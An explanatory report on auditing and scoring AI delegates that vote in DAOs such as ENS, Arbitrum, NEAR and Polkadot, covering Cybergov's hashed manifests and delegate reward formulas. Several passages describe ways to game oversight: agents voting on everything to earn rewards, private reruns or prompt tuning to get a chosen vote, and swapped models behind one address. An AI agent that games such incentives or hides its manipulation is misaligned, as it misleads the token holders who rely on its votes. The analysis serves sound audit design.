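# Auditing and rating AI agents that vote in decentralised governance

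## AI agents as voters in blockchain organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that manages shared funds or software through votes. A blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, records those votes or carries them out. Members usually hold tokens that give them votes. Since 2024, a few DAOs have had AI agents among their voters. An AI delegate is an agent that votes with power others have assigned to it, and its principal is the person or group on whose behalf it votes. Auditing such an agent means checking how it reached its votes and whether they served the principal. Rating it means turning the findings into a judgement or a number so that token holders can decide how much to rely on it.

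### Tokens, delegation and quorums

In most DAOs, each token carries one vote, so someone with 10,000 tokens outvotes a thousand people with nine each. Holders who do not want to read every proposal can delegate their voting power to another participant while keeping their tokens. Delegation is compulsory in ENS DAO, which governs the Ethereum Name Service, a system of readable names for blockchain addresses. According to ENS, tokens count only once the holder has delegated them, so holders who want to cast their own votes delegate to themselves.

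A quorum is the minimum voting power that must take part for a result to be valid. ENS DAO requires a quorum of one million tokens and 50% approval, according to its *Voting Period Bulletin* (2026). In its on-chain votes, only For and Abstain count towards the quorum, so abstaining helps a proposal reach it. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reported an interim count of 712,320 tokens for and 66,730 abstaining in a July 2026 vote, and all 779,050 counted towards the quorum.

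Many DAOs hold some votes off the blockchain and others on it. Off-chain votes usually take place on Snapshot, a website where token holders sign their votes with a crypto wallet and pay no fee. People then have to carry out the result. On-chain votes go to a program on the blockchain, which can move the money itself if the proposal passes. In ENS DAO, social proposals passed on Snapshot are binding only by custom. A member needs 10,000 tokens to put a proposal on Snapshot and 100,000 to put one on-chain. The on-chain vote lasts about seven days instead of five, and a successful proposal waits at least two more days before it executes. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) describes a trade-off in which Snapshot is cheap but leaves a weaker public record, while on-chain votes cost fees but leave a permanent one. The stakes are also lower when an AI delegate votes on Snapshot, because people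 can still decline to act on a bad result.

Some vote results become binding only after several further steps. In November 2026, token holders of NEAR, a blockchain whose governance body is the House of Stake, voted to lower the ceiling on new tokens from 2.5% to 1.6% a year. According to The Block's *NEAR governance approves proposal to cut token issuance ceiling to 1.6%* (2026), the change still required a review by a Security Council, a 90-day grace period, and a software upgrade that the network's validators must adopt.

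### One proposal from forum post to execution

In January 2026 Blockful, a software and security firm, posted *[Temp Check] Delegation Incentives Program* on the ENS forum. It proposed to pay active delegates, and the token holders who delegate to them, for 90 days. Delegates would count as active if they had voted on at least seven of the last ten on-chain proposals. Delegators would share 90% of each month's pool, and delegates would share the other 10%.

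In the thread, Nick Johnson, a co-founder of ENS, asked for exact average balances instead of daily snapshots, and for a script that anyone could use to reproduce the payments. Blockful agreed to both changes. Johnson also objected to the caps on individual payments because they would give holders a reason to split their tokens among several accounts. Blockful conceded the point but kept the caps for the pilot.

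The proposal passed on Snapshot, but that vote moved no money. An executable version followed on 29 June, to transfer 90,000 ENS and 5 ETH from the treasury to a wallet that elected stewards control. ENS DAO's *[6.47][Executable] Delegation Incentives Program (Funding Transfer)* (2026) records that voting closed on 6 July with 1.34 million tokens for and 2.57 tokens against, that the proposal entered the queue the same morning, and that it executed on 15 July, two weeks after the programme's planned start. Meanwhile, a participant in the forum thread of the same name had simulated the transaction and posted the commands for repeating the test. Until the transfer executed, four of the eight members of the Security Council could have cancelled it. The DAO's documentation carries the same text under a different number, as avsa.eth's *[EP 6.48] [Executable] Delegation Incentives Program (Funding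 Transfer)*, so the number 6.47 does not reliably identify the proposal.

A proposal to renew the Security Council, which went on-chain three minutes later, failed by 3.86 million tokens to 1.14 million in ENS DAO's count, though delegates had already approved the renewal on Snapshot. The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote* (2026) reports that in June Johnson had delegated some 3.26 million tokens to himself, about half of the active voting power. He voted no, saying he wanted a council but not with those members. He evidently did not vote on delegation incentives, since the total turnout there was less than half his holding.

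### Why DAOs turned to agents

Reading proposals takes work, and a single holder seldom changes the result. Jansen and Verdot cite turnout of 20–30% of token holders even on critical votes. Blockful's January post counted only 55 active addresses at ENS under the seven-in-ten test, and just 26 of them had more than 10 ENS in voting power. The page for ENS DAO's *[EP 6.39] [Executable] Treasury Flow Automation* (2026), a vote held that April, lists 60 addresses and 1.31 million votes.

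Delegation to people raises the share of tokens that vote, but it also concentrates voting power. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) attributes this partly to web design, because sites such as Tally sort delegates by voting power by default, which steers new delegations to those who already have the most. Insiders add to the concentration. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on DAOs, reports an analysis of 872 DAOs which found that in 7.54% of them, the project's own contributors had on average enough voting power to steer decisions alone.

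Paying delegates does not fully solve the problem. In *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, Beccuti and Schneider (2026) model representatives who care only about their pay and their effort. They prove that when the evidence available beforehand favours one side, no payment rule can make an honest vote strictly the best choice at every level of effort. A commenter on the ENS forum expected holders to set up software that would vote on everything to collect the reward. Counting votes alone cannot distinguish that software from a careful AI delegate.

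At ENS, the burden on delegates lies more in reading and debate than in the number of proposals put to a vote. On-chain votes are rare there. One delegate who had started in November wrote in the January thread that only two had come up so far. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* also placed the burden on the forum, where weak proposals took up the most attention, and so put a screening dashboard ahead of any voting agent.

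Some holders do not want a delegate. According to House of Stake, 425 addresses had locked NEAR tokens to gain voting power by March 2026, but only 139 of them had delegated it to another address. House of Stake concluded that such holders tend to want direct influence, and it paused its scheme of officially endorsed delegates. A shared AI delegate would face the same reluctance. An agent that votes on its owner's values might face less, though nobody at NEAR has yet been able to test this.

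### Whom the agents vote for

AI delegates differ most in who their principal is, and therefore in whose wishes an auditor should compare the votes with.

A personal agent votes on behalf of one member. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed such agents in February 2026. According to Rodrigues (2026), each member would have an AI model trained on their own values, which would vote on thousands of decisions and flag only the critical ones for the member. Cryptographic proofs and protected computing environments would hide the voter's identity and data, partly to prevent bribery and coercion. Prediction markets would reward good proposals and filter out spam. Buterin does not want one AI in charge of everyone, and Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes him as calling "AI becomes the government" dystopian.

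NEAR had a similar idea. NEAR Foundation's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* proposed archetypes, which are base personas for the main clusters of opinion among holders. A holder could then refine an archetype into a "digital twin" with a private memory. The draft scheduled the twins for early 2026 and cited Event Horizon, which builds voting agents, as an example. Readers found the draft overloaded, and the final roadmap cut it to three products, including a single delegate that holders might later copy and personalise. Buterin's agents and NEAR's digital twins were both still plans in late 2026.

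In its 2024 experiment, Blockful took another approach by publishing each agent's bias and letting token holders decide whether to delegate to it. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* gives the instructions for one agent, pg.aidelegates.eth, which was to favour open-source public goods that benefit the ENS community. For each new proposal, the agent processed this bias, the DAO's constitution and the proposal text, then voted yes or no and published a rationale explaining its vote. By Blockful's own account in *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO*, these agents cast binding votes on-chain in ENS DAO. The same post announced five agents for Arbitrum, another large DAO, and a plan to request one million ARB tokens of voting power for each. The thread ends with a promise to post that request. All the agents ran on Blockful's servers, so holders could read the bias but had to trust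 that the firm was using it. Blockful named verifiable models among its likely next steps.

Other developers want one agent to serve the whole organisation. The DeGov Agent votes shortly before the deadline, based on the proposal text, community comments and poll sentiment. It formally represents the holders who delegate to it, but it takes input from everybody. DeGov's *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?* describes it as live in ENS DAO and in Lazy Summer, a finance protocol. This sales pitch to a third community cites a listing in the ENS documentation, which is not evidence of any particular vote. Cybergov, which votes on the Polkadot network, is also meant to serve the whole organisation.

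NEAR had the most ambitious plans for AI voters. In *H-AI-L to the Chief*, Rettig (2025) announced work on an "AI President" for the network. The final roadmap was more modest. In it, a delegate agent was due in the first quarter of 2026 and would vote according to the dashboard's evaluations, including a proposal's fit with NEAR's mission and priorities. Planned upgrades included ways for holders to follow the agent's reasoning and rate its votes. The dashboard reached an alpha release. One group that welcomed it thought it was too early to give an agent much voting power and asked for a limit. The delegate agent does not appear in House of Stake's programme for April to December 2026. In the forum thread *HSP-XXX*, on a proposed due-diligence team, a member who was eager for such agents complained that nobody was publishing progress updates.

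Agents that take part in governance are also rare in the wider market. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 855 projects that combine AI and blockchains and had a traded token on 1 September 2026. Ninety-one mentioned governance, DAOs, voting or proposals, but on a close reading only ten described agents that take part in governance. Most of the rest used these terms for ordinary voting rights or for rules that bind agents. Shen and colleagues call agents in governance "largely a blueprint". Their count relies on projects' own descriptions, so it can include agents that have never voted. It can also miss agents without a token, because the sample covers only projects with traded tokens.

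### Three questions for an audit

In a process audit, the auditor checks whether the declared model, instructions and data produced a vote. The auditor can also check whether the vote matched what the principal wanted, and the share of matches over many decisions is the agent's fidelity. Finally, the auditor can ask whether the vote was good for the principal, but this requires a judgement about consequences that the auditor cannot make from the logs and the principal's stated wishes alone.

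In a hypothetical case, a DAO votes on lending $2 million from its treasury to a trading firm. Ines has delegated 60,000 tokens to an agent whose operator has published the model's name, the full prompt and the list of documents it reads. She would vote for the loan because she wants the treasury to earn interest, but the firm will default within a year and her tokens will lose value. Without her tokens, the count is 980,000 for and 970,000 against, so her agent's vote decides the result.

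Suppose the agent abstains. The logs show that the declared model processed the declared documents, and the published prompt includes a line about abstaining when a borrower discloses no accounts, so a process audit finds nothing wrong. But Ines wanted the agent to vote yes. The loan passes anyway, by 10,000 votes, and she loses money on it.

Suppose the operator had secretly switched to a cheaper model, which voted for the loan. Ines gets the vote she wanted, but the process audit fails and she still loses money.

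The operator, who owns a rival lender, might instead override the agent by hand and vote against the loan. That vote would break the declared procedure and go against the token holder's wishes, but it would defeat the loan by 50,000 votes and spare her the loss.

The vote against deserves credit only in light of what anyone could have known at the time. If the firm had a one in fifty chance of defaulting and was offering generous interest, refusing was a poor decision that happened to turn out well, and a rating based only on outcomes would reward the operator for it.

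## Voting records and delegate dashboards

An auditor of Ines's agent would start with its public vote. The record usually contains the address that voted, the option it chose, the voting power behind it and the time. Some voters also publish a rationale, either with the vote or in a separate forum post.

The voting power in the record is a balance from one fixed moment. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, an on-chain proposal usually waits for a set period, and then a snapshot of all balances permanently fixes each address's voting power. The Snapshot website shows the snapshot time for each vote (*An Empirical Study on Snapshot DAOs*, 2022). An auditor needs that time to work out whom an agent represented. If Ines had delegated her tokens a day after the snapshot, they would not have counted in the agent's vote on the loan.

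A rationale can add information that the vote leaves out. In *Resubmission*, a team asked Polkadot's treasury for 130,000 USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, to build an "accountability explorer" for governance data called Clarys.AI. Voters rejected the request, with 93% against. The vote of one group, Permanence DAO, appears only as a no, but the group commented that two of its members had voted for the request, two had voted against and two had abstained, and that its policy required at least four votes in favour. A rationale can also seem inconsistent with the vote. The PBA Alumni Voting DAO wrote that it had voted yes, but it listed mostly objections and ended by saying that a no today may become a yes tomorrow. A dashboard that only counts rationales would give both groups the same credit.

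Voting records don't show whether a person or an AI agent controls an address, because anyone who holds its cryptographic key can vote with it. Contract accounts, which are programs on the blockchain that can hold tokens and vote, are easier to trace. *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* (2026) searches the program behind a DAO's voting power for functions with "delegate" in their names, then reads the logs of those functions to find delegations by contract accounts. This method would miss an agent that runs on a company's server and votes from an ordinary address.

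The relation between a delegate and its principal can be unclear. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) separates delegates who get at least half of their voting power from a single holder from those with broader support. Delegates with broader support held about 60% of delegated tokens in ENS DAO, but less than 10% in Compound and Uniswap, two finance protocols. In many of the single-holder cases, the same party may control both the delegate's address and the holder's. If an AI delegate has one large backer, that backer might be its own operator.

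The record also lacks the agent's instructions, its model version and the documents it read. It doesn't show what Ines wanted either, because her delegation names an address but includes no voting instructions.

### From records to figures

A delegate dashboard collects voting records and displays figures for each delegate. Arbitrum's records are in several places. Entropy Advisors' *Arbitrum DAO* (2025) describes a process of about five weeks, in which a proposal spends at least seven days on the forum, then goes to a Snapshot vote, and then to a binding on-chain vote through Tally, the delegation and voting website.

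*Rewarding Active Delegates* (2026) reports the July results of an Arbitrum programme that pays delegates for voting. Staff listed the five proposals whose voting had ended that month. The 35 enrolled delegates could have cast 175 votes on these and cast 117, a participation rate of 66.86%. Staff then searched the forum for a rationale for each vote and accepted only those posted within 120 hours of the end of voting. Seventy of the 117 votes (59.83%) had an accepted rationale. When a delegate had edited a post, staff checked its revision history to see when the rationale first appeared, because a delegate could otherwise post a placeholder in time and fill it in later.

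Which proposals are counted affects every later figure. In SEEDGov's *[DIP v1.0]Delegates Incentive Program Announcements & Updates*, the manager of an earlier Arbitrum programme left two cancelled on-chain votes out of September's count. Otherwise, a delegate who had voted on neither would have lost points.

Some dashboards could also show how often a delegate votes on the winning side, measured as the share of their votes that match the final result. This figure can be hard to interpret. ENS DAO's vote to fund delegation incentives was nearly unanimous, so almost everyone who voted was on the winning side. Large delegates also help produce the results they match. Johnson's vote against the ENS Security Council renewal would count as a vote on the winning side, even though his own tokens decided the result.

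Forum activity is harder to count than votes. Karma, a company that builds dashboards for DAOs, scores it by averaging a delegate's percentile ranks on six measures: proposals discussed, proposals initiated, posts written, topics started, likes received and posts read. Tally added this forum score and an overall Karma score to its Arbitrum delegate pages. Every measure except likes received depends only on how much the delegate does.

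### Two scoring formulas

The Karma score gives forum activity a weight of 1, off-chain votes a weight of 3 and on-chain votes a weight of 5. If F is the forum score and S and T are the percentages of Snapshot and on-chain votes cast, then on a scale of 0 to 100:

Karma score = (F + 3S + 5T) / 9

Karma uses different weights for different DAOs. For ENS, it gave off-chain voting a weight of 3 and creating a proposal on the forum a weight of 10.

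Arbitrum's Delegate Incentive Program used a longer formula and paid delegates according to the result. Version 1.7, which voters approved in August 2025, appears in full in SEED Gov's *[Non-Constitutional]*:

Total = (15P + 20S + 25T) × M + D + B

P is the share of on-chain votes the delegate cast over the past 90 days, and S and T are the shares the delegate cast of that month's Snapshot and on-chain votes. All three range from 0 to 1. M is a multiplier for voting power. It equals 0.00000005063 times the delegate's average monthly ARB, plus 0.7974685, so it rises from 0.8 at 50,000 ARB to 1.0 at four million.

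D is a feedback score of up to 40 points. The programme manager rates a delegate's comments from 1 to 10 on relevance, depth, timing, clarity and effect on the decision, then multiplies the result by a factor for taking part in many discussions. B is a bonus of up to 30 points for attending calls and for exceptional contributions.

Suppose a human delegate and an AI delegate each hold one million ARB in voting power, which gives each a multiplier of 0.848. The human votes on 80% of proposals of every kind and has a forum score of 70. She earns 40 of the 50 rating points and takes part in 80% of discussions, a rate that gets a factor of 1.2 in the programme's example. The AI delegate votes on everything and never posts. Neither earns a bonus. The last column shows the AI delegate's results if it also writes comments that earn the same marks as hers.

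| | Human delegate | Silent AI delegate | AI delegate that comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Forum score | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| **Karma score** | **78.9** | **88.9** | **96.7** |
| Voting points after multiplier | 40.7 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Feedback points | 38.4 | 0 | 38.4 |
| **Arbitrum total** | **79.1** | **50.9** | **89.3** |

The silent agent's Karma score is ten points higher than the human's. Arbitrum's formula puts the human well ahead because it reserves 40 points for comments that someone has read and judged. The silent agent still clears the 50-point minimum for payment, and the formula gives it about $1,030 for the month before the limit on tokens per tier. In *[DIP v1.7]Delegate Incentive Program Questions and Feedback*, the programme's manager acknowledged that the framework already gave 60 points just for voting. Only the multiplier limits this. A delegate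 with a perfect voting record and no comments needs about 708,000 ARB to reach 50 points, and at the entry requirement of 500,000 it would score 49.4 and earn nothing.

### When voting costs almost nothing

Turnout used to be weak evidence of care, because someone who voted on nearly everything had probably spent time on it. An agent can cast another vote with almost no effort. Under version 1.7, software that votes on everything, as the ENS commenter expected, would earn the same 60 points before the multiplier as a careful agent. If every agent votes on everything, turnout can no longer distinguish good agents from bad ones, although it can still distinguish agents from people. Turnout was still informative about Arbitrum's human delegates in July 2026, when sixteen had voted on all five proposals and five had voted on none.

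*Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that in Arbitrum, AI agents raised the number of voters per proposal on the Event Horizon platform, while human participation stayed far below its target.

Rationales have the same weakness, because a language model can write one for every vote in seconds. Arbitrum's delegates, by comparison, gave no timely rationale for about 40% of their July votes, and lost 10% of the reward for each of those proposals. Obol's *Delegate Reputation Score & Compensation* describes a score from 0 to 100 based on votes, submitted rationales and forum engagement, all of which an agent can produce in bulk. Tally's *Delegate Reputation Score (DRS)* suggests extra points for delegates who explain at least half of their votes, which an agent would earn automatically.

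Tally also recommended giving forum contributions two to three times the weight of raw votes, and named Arbitrum and Obol as DAOs that had done so and reached consensus faster. This fits poorly with Arbitrum's own figures, since version 1.7 gave up to 60 points for voting and 40 for feedback, and SEEDGov (2025) reported that 70.10% of the money paid between November 2024 and April 2025 had gone to voting activity. A higher forum weight would also favour agents that write a lot, unless somebody assesses the quality of the writing.

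SEEDGov announced early in Arbitrum's Delegate Incentive Program that it would no longer count comments written with AI. When a participant asked how anyone could prove AI authorship, SEEDGov replied that its team read every comment and had learned to recognise spam. It later expelled two delegates because they had posted similar comments on the same proposals within a short time of each other and relied heavily on ChatGPT, according to *Delegate Incentive Program Removal Wave #1*. One participant in that thread pointed out that a model's reply to a pasted proposal can look much like a translation of someone's own notes. He suggested rewarding poor comments less, whether a person or an AI had written them.

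Version 1.7 was closer to his position. A comment counted if it had changed a proposal or if the proposer, the programme manager, or a contributor with at least 500,000 delegated ARB vouched for it. An agent cannot meet that test just by posting many comments. But the test depends on a few people's judgement, and SEEDGov had already found that disputes over subjective scores were taking up a growing share of its work. Under version 1.7, delegates could contest a vote count but not a feedback score.

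The next programme dropped feedback scores. Frisson's *Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program* proposed paying only for votes and published rationales, and excluding platforms that enable AI agents. Voters passed the proposal in December 2025. According to OpCo's *RAD Kick-off Update* (2026), delegates had to pass identity checks and sign a grant agreement with OpCo, the body that runs the programme. The checks establish who receives the money, but a person who passes them could still let a model choose every vote and write every rationale.

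### Matching holders with delegates

A holder who wants to delegate needs to know how a delegate is likely to vote, which they cannot learn from an activity score. Several teams have therefore tried to match holders with delegates by past votes or stated values. *Fairness in Token Delegation* proposes combining voting histories with topics from forum discussions to measure how well holders and delegates align.

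Droll, Kaushik and Messias outline a three-part system in *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*. Language models would extract a delegate's values from past votes and forum posts. A recommender would then score each delegate on shared values, intentions and voting activity. After a token holder delegates, a monitor would send a warning if the delegate's conduct changed or the delegate became less active. The framework is a research plan, with a prototype and field study still to come. Droll and colleagues say its problems include handling ideological data and the risk that someone could poison the AI model.

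DRepTalk is a working tool for Cardano, a blockchain whose delegates are called DReps. Its guide, *How to delegate your voting power to a Cardano DRep*, explains that holders state how they would have voted on real past decisions. The site then ranks DReps by how closely their on-chain votes match those answers, and links to written rationales where they exist. The matching runs in the holder's browser, so the answers never leave the device. The guide also advises holders to look for recent activity, published rationales and a complete profile, all of which an AI delegate could easily provide.

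Project DAVOS was a mockup when its team asked Polkadot's treasury for $25,000 to build a first version in six weeks. Holders would describe their values in their own words or choose a template, and several language models would match them with delegates using profiles drawn from delegates' voting histories. The first version would run on a central server, and later versions would run on protected hardware that could show that nobody had altered the prompts. The team argued that contextual reasoning would be harder to game than a fixed formula, but this is doubtful where the models also read forum posts, since delegates could write posts to influence their matches. A Cardano proposal, *DRep Explorer and Matching Algorithm*, requested 120,000 ada for a similar tool but was not funded.

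None of these descriptions includes a label for AI delegates. This matters for matching because an operator can replace an agent's model or prompt while keeping its address. The holder would then see a close match based on a different model's votes. The kind of monitoring Droll and colleagues propose could detect the change, but only after the new model had voted differently often enough to stand out.

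### Gaps in the data

Dashboard data can also be wrong or incomplete. Karma leaves the forum score blank if a delegate has not linked a forum account to a voting address, and by default it tracks only the 500 delegates with the most voting power. A small AI delegate would therefore have no figures on Karma until its operator created a profile.

On the Arbitrum forum, a reader noticed that Karma's scores ranked a delegate with 32 likes above one with 248. The forum had limited how much data Karma could download, so the scores rested on incomplete counts, but Karma found no fault in its formula. CuriaLab has since offered a rival forum score, which its *Curia Forum Score Integration* describes as "an alternative source of truth".

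A count can miss an off-chain vote. OpCo's *RAD Bi-annual Transparency Report* (2026) states that an automated job missed one of April's four Snapshot votes. The first results listed $14,500 in rewards, and the corrected total was $20,000. The report's summary table still lists three proposals for April. A similar error could change a delegate's participation rate even if the delegate did nothing differently.

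Votes on the same proposal can also be recorded in different places. hvax.eth, in *[ARBITRUM] Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program*, put a copy of the Arbitrum proposal to a vote in Event Horizon's own Snapshot space. An auditor who searched only Arbitrum's space would miss that vote. Searching every space returns irrelevant results, because anyone can create a space that refers to any token. *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* therefore excludes spaces with fewer than 50 followers, but this filter might also remove an agent's space that has few followers.

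Auditors also need to check the text of a proposal. Voting on version 1.7 of the incentive programme ended on 7 August 2025, but Goverland, an app for following DAO votes, lists the proposal as updated on 29 May 2026. It lists Frisson's rewards proposal as updated in June 2026, almost six months after voting closed. Goverland's timeline does not show what changed, and the updates may have been to the app's own data rather than the wording. Still, an auditor reading the page today cannot assume that an agent read the same text. A dated copy with a cryptographic fingerprint would let the auditor check.

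Links to delegate profiles stop working when the websites hosting them close. Arbitrum's application form for paid delegates asked for links to their profiles on Snapshot, Tally and Karma, and Tally announced in March 2026 that it was shutting down. Its chief executive, Dennison Bertram, wrote that there was not yet a venture-backed business in governance tools for decentralised protocols. Hundreds of organisations had used Tally, and it had no contact details for many of the smaller ones.

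The votes remain on the blockchain, but people need another way to cast and read them. *[RFC] Governance Platform Migration & Staking Continuity* (2026) warned that ZKsync, another blockchain network, depended on Tally for its on-chain voting. At ENS, Blockful offered a replacement that combines voting with information about voting power and risks. Tally's support for Arbitrum ended after a round of Security Council elections. Dennison wrote in *End of Arbitrum Support on Tally* that the Arbitrum Foundation had withdrawn from a deal to license the software permanently and was building its own interface. Scores and delegate profiles that existed only on Tally's pages do not move to a new site unless someone copies them.

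x23.ai had closed earlier, on 21 September 2025, giving "healthier unit economics" elsewhere as a reason. The service used language models to summarise forum posts, Snapshot votes and code from 29 DAOs. In *X23.ai*, its developer promised synthetic profiles that would show how and why delegates voted. He also presented one Arbitrum programme as closed when the proposal to close it was five days old and had not gone to a vote. When a delegate corrected him, he replied that the AI summary had been right and that he had read only the headline.

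## Proving how a vote was produced

An operator can fill the gaps in the public voting record by publishing the instructions and documents behind each vote, along with evidence, usually a cryptographic hash, that nobody has changed them since. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so anyone who has the published string can check whether a file is the original.

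Cybergov, the AI delegate on Polkadot, uses this method. Its developer, Karim, describes the system in *Cybergov V0*. He worked alone and wanted almost no daily maintenance, but he expected critics to accuse him of steering the votes.

### From a proposal to a Cybergov vote

An hourly job checks the network for new proposals. When it finds one, a machine that Karim controls downloads the text from Subsquare, a website for following Polkadot votes. A language model then prepares the text for the voting models by answering a few simple questions about it. This model has no vote, and Karim calls it neutral.

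Next, Karim's machine starts a job on a GitHub runner, one of the code-hosting company's servers, where anyone can see the job's output. The runner fetches Cybergov's public code and the prepared text, then sends the text to three language models with different instructions. Balthazar's instructions focus on Polkadot's competitive position, Melchior's on growth and developer activity, and Caspar's on long-term survival. Each model returns a vote of aye, nay or abstain, with a written rationale.

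Cybergov combines the three models' answers into one vote using a rule that Karim set out in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, his application to become a delegate. It votes aye or nay if at least two models choose that vote, and otherwise abstains. Karim hoped that three models, each somewhat better than a coin toss, would judge better together than any one alone.

The runner hashes the inputs and outputs and lists the hashes in a manifest file, along with the code version. It then hashes the manifest and prints that hash in its public log. Karim's machine sends the vote and the manifest's hash to the blockchain in a single batch, then posts the rationales as a comment on the proposal. The account that holds the delegated voting power stays on an offline device, and a proxy account with narrower rights casts the votes.

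### What an outsider can check

An auditor would download the manifest and check that its hash matches the one on the blockchain, then hash each file in the manifest and compare the results. The auditor can also read the prompts in the recorded version of the code and confirm that the three answers lead to the vote that Cybergov cast. If Karim rewrote a rationale afterwards, its hash would no longer match, and a vote he cast by hand would have no corresponding GitHub run. Holders who delegated to Blockful's agents had no comparable check.

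These checks cover the files from the moment the runner receives them. Before that, Karim's own machine downloads and prepares the text. If the prepared text left out a $200,000 item from a proposal's budget, every hash would still match, because the runner hashes whatever it receives.

Karim concedes that he could forge the inputs, but writes that he has no reason to and that he could not do it without being noticed. Someone could detect a forgery only by comparing the prepared text with the proposal as it stood at the time. That requires a dated copy saved by someone else, because proposers can edit their text later, as Karim complains.

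The three models also require trust. Karim did not want to run them on his own servers, because critics would suspect him of interfering, so he relied on outside providers. GitHub's log can show that a request went out and an answer came back, but not which model computed the answer. Karim's application named OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. With an intermediary like that, an auditor has to trust both the service and the company running the model.

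The prompts are public, and Karim accepts suggestions for changing them, but nobody can tell from a prompt's hash whether its author tried forty versions and kept the one that rejected a rival's proposals.

### Repeated runs and replaced files

Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, a dishonest operator could keep running it until the desired vote came up. If the three models together had a 30% chance of producing an aye, five independent runs would give at least one aye 83% of the time.

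Karim cites the numbering of the GitHub runs as evidence that he did not discard any results. Consecutive numbers for consecutive proposals would support this, but the numbering covers only public runs. An operator could rehearse in private, adjust the prompt or the prepared text until the models gave the answer he wanted, and then make a single public run. This works better the more predictable a model is, which is a problem because auditors also want predictable models.

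Some repeated runs are legitimate. Anyone can ask for a re-vote on Cybergov's public issue tracker, and Karim also allowed new runs after a glitch or a nonsensical answer. But proposers have a reason to ask for another run only after a nay, so even honest re-votes could gradually tilt the results towards approval. To judge this, an auditor would need to know who asked for each re-vote and what the first run had returned.

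According to *Cybergov V0*, every comment links to the latest vote on a proposal. In test-network comments under Subsquare's *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot's Treasury*, the links to the vote, the input text and the manifest contain the proposal's number but no vote number, and the GitHub link leads to a list of runs instead of one run. After a re-vote, the links in the first comment would therefore open the files for the second vote. The first manifest's hash would still be on the blockchain, so a careful reader could tell that the files did not match, but could not recover the originals from it. Karim planned a script that would point old comments to the right files.

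The test comments also repeat the same rationale at least eight times under a discussion of treasury income, although it concerns a different proposal, one about an AI governance tool. This happened on a test site, so it is weak evidence about real votes, but it shows that a valid set of files can be attached to the wrong discussion.

Cybergov abstains if a proposal relies heavily on outside links, because the linked documents can change after the vote. Karim had found that many such documents were already missing or locked. This policy keeps the inputs checkable, but it keeps information from the models. One commenter on *Cybergov V0* pointed out that linked documents often contain the budget and detailed milestones. A proposer who expected a nay could get an abstention instead by moving the budget into an online document.

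### Promises and the working system

Several features changed between Karim's application and the system he described after building it.

| Application | System described later |
|---|---|
| Open-source models at temperature 0 or close to it | Models from outside providers, with no stated temperature |
| Files for every vote stored on IPFS | Files in ordinary cloud storage |
| Extraction of links, with further lookups if needed | Abstention if a proposal relies heavily on links |
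| A briefing with the token price, treasury balance and recent decisions | The proposal text, with answers to simple questions about it |
| A script for checking the inputs, prompts and outputs behind each vote | Public code, a hashed manifest and checking scripts |

The change in storage explains the problem with old comments. IPFS is a file-sharing network that derives a file's address from its hash, so a link to one version can never lead to another. Ordinary cloud storage lets a new file replace an old one at the same address. But files on IPFS disappear if nobody keeps hosting them, and Karim noted that most IPFS links in past proposals were dead.

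To repeat an agent's vote, an auditor needs the same version of the model that produced it. If the model is open-source, anyone with suitable hardware can run it again, even years later. If a company runs the model and keeps its weights (the numbers that training produced) private, the auditor can repeat the vote only while the company still offers that version.

Two of the models also swapped roles. The application assigned Caspar the network's health in the short to medium term, and Melchior its security and long-term resilience. In the published rationales, Melchior argues for growth and Caspar for survival. The swap may be harmless, but an auditor who relied on the application instead of the prompts recorded with each vote would check both models against the wrong instructions.

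Cybergov had official backing for only a few months. yay.oi (2025) reported in *DV Rebooted* that the Web3 Foundation, which helped launch Polkadot, had chosen Cybergov and another AI agent, GoverNoun AI, for its delegation programme. Each received 200,000 DOT, Polkadot's token, in voting power. The seven DAOs in the programme received two million and had to vote on at least half of all proposals, but the AI agents had no minimum. Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices* lists the group's term as 1 September 2025 to 15 January 2026.

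The foundation announced in December that it would not choose another group, and *Returning to Its Roots* (Web3 Foundation, 2026) lists the programme among those that have ended. The foundation attributed the decision to a change in its priorities, not to problems with the programme or the people in it. Cybergov therefore lost this voting power for reasons unrelated to an audit of its votes. Karim had said the project would be a success if at least one party other than the foundation delegated to it.

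### Why the same input can give different votes

Even with every file, an auditor often can't reproduce a vote exactly, even when everyone is honest. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and scores every possible next token. When its temperature setting is above 0, it picks among them partly at random. At temperature 0, it always picks the highest-scoring token, which should make its answers repeatable.

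The scores can vary slightly because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. With only three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

*LLM-42* (2026) explains that a provider processes requests from many users together in batches of varying size, and the program on the graphics chip changes its order of addition to suit the batch size. The same prompt can therefore receive slightly different scores depending on what else the provider is processing. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that users see different answers even when the computation is perfectly repeatable for a given batch, because they cannot control which batch their request joins.

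These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small change early in a rationale can lead to a different argument and a different vote.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether checking for identical answers could reveal that a service had switched models. They ran Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on their own machines, always taking the highest-scoring token, and compared the answers with those from several commercial services. The answers never matched exactly across 100 prompts.

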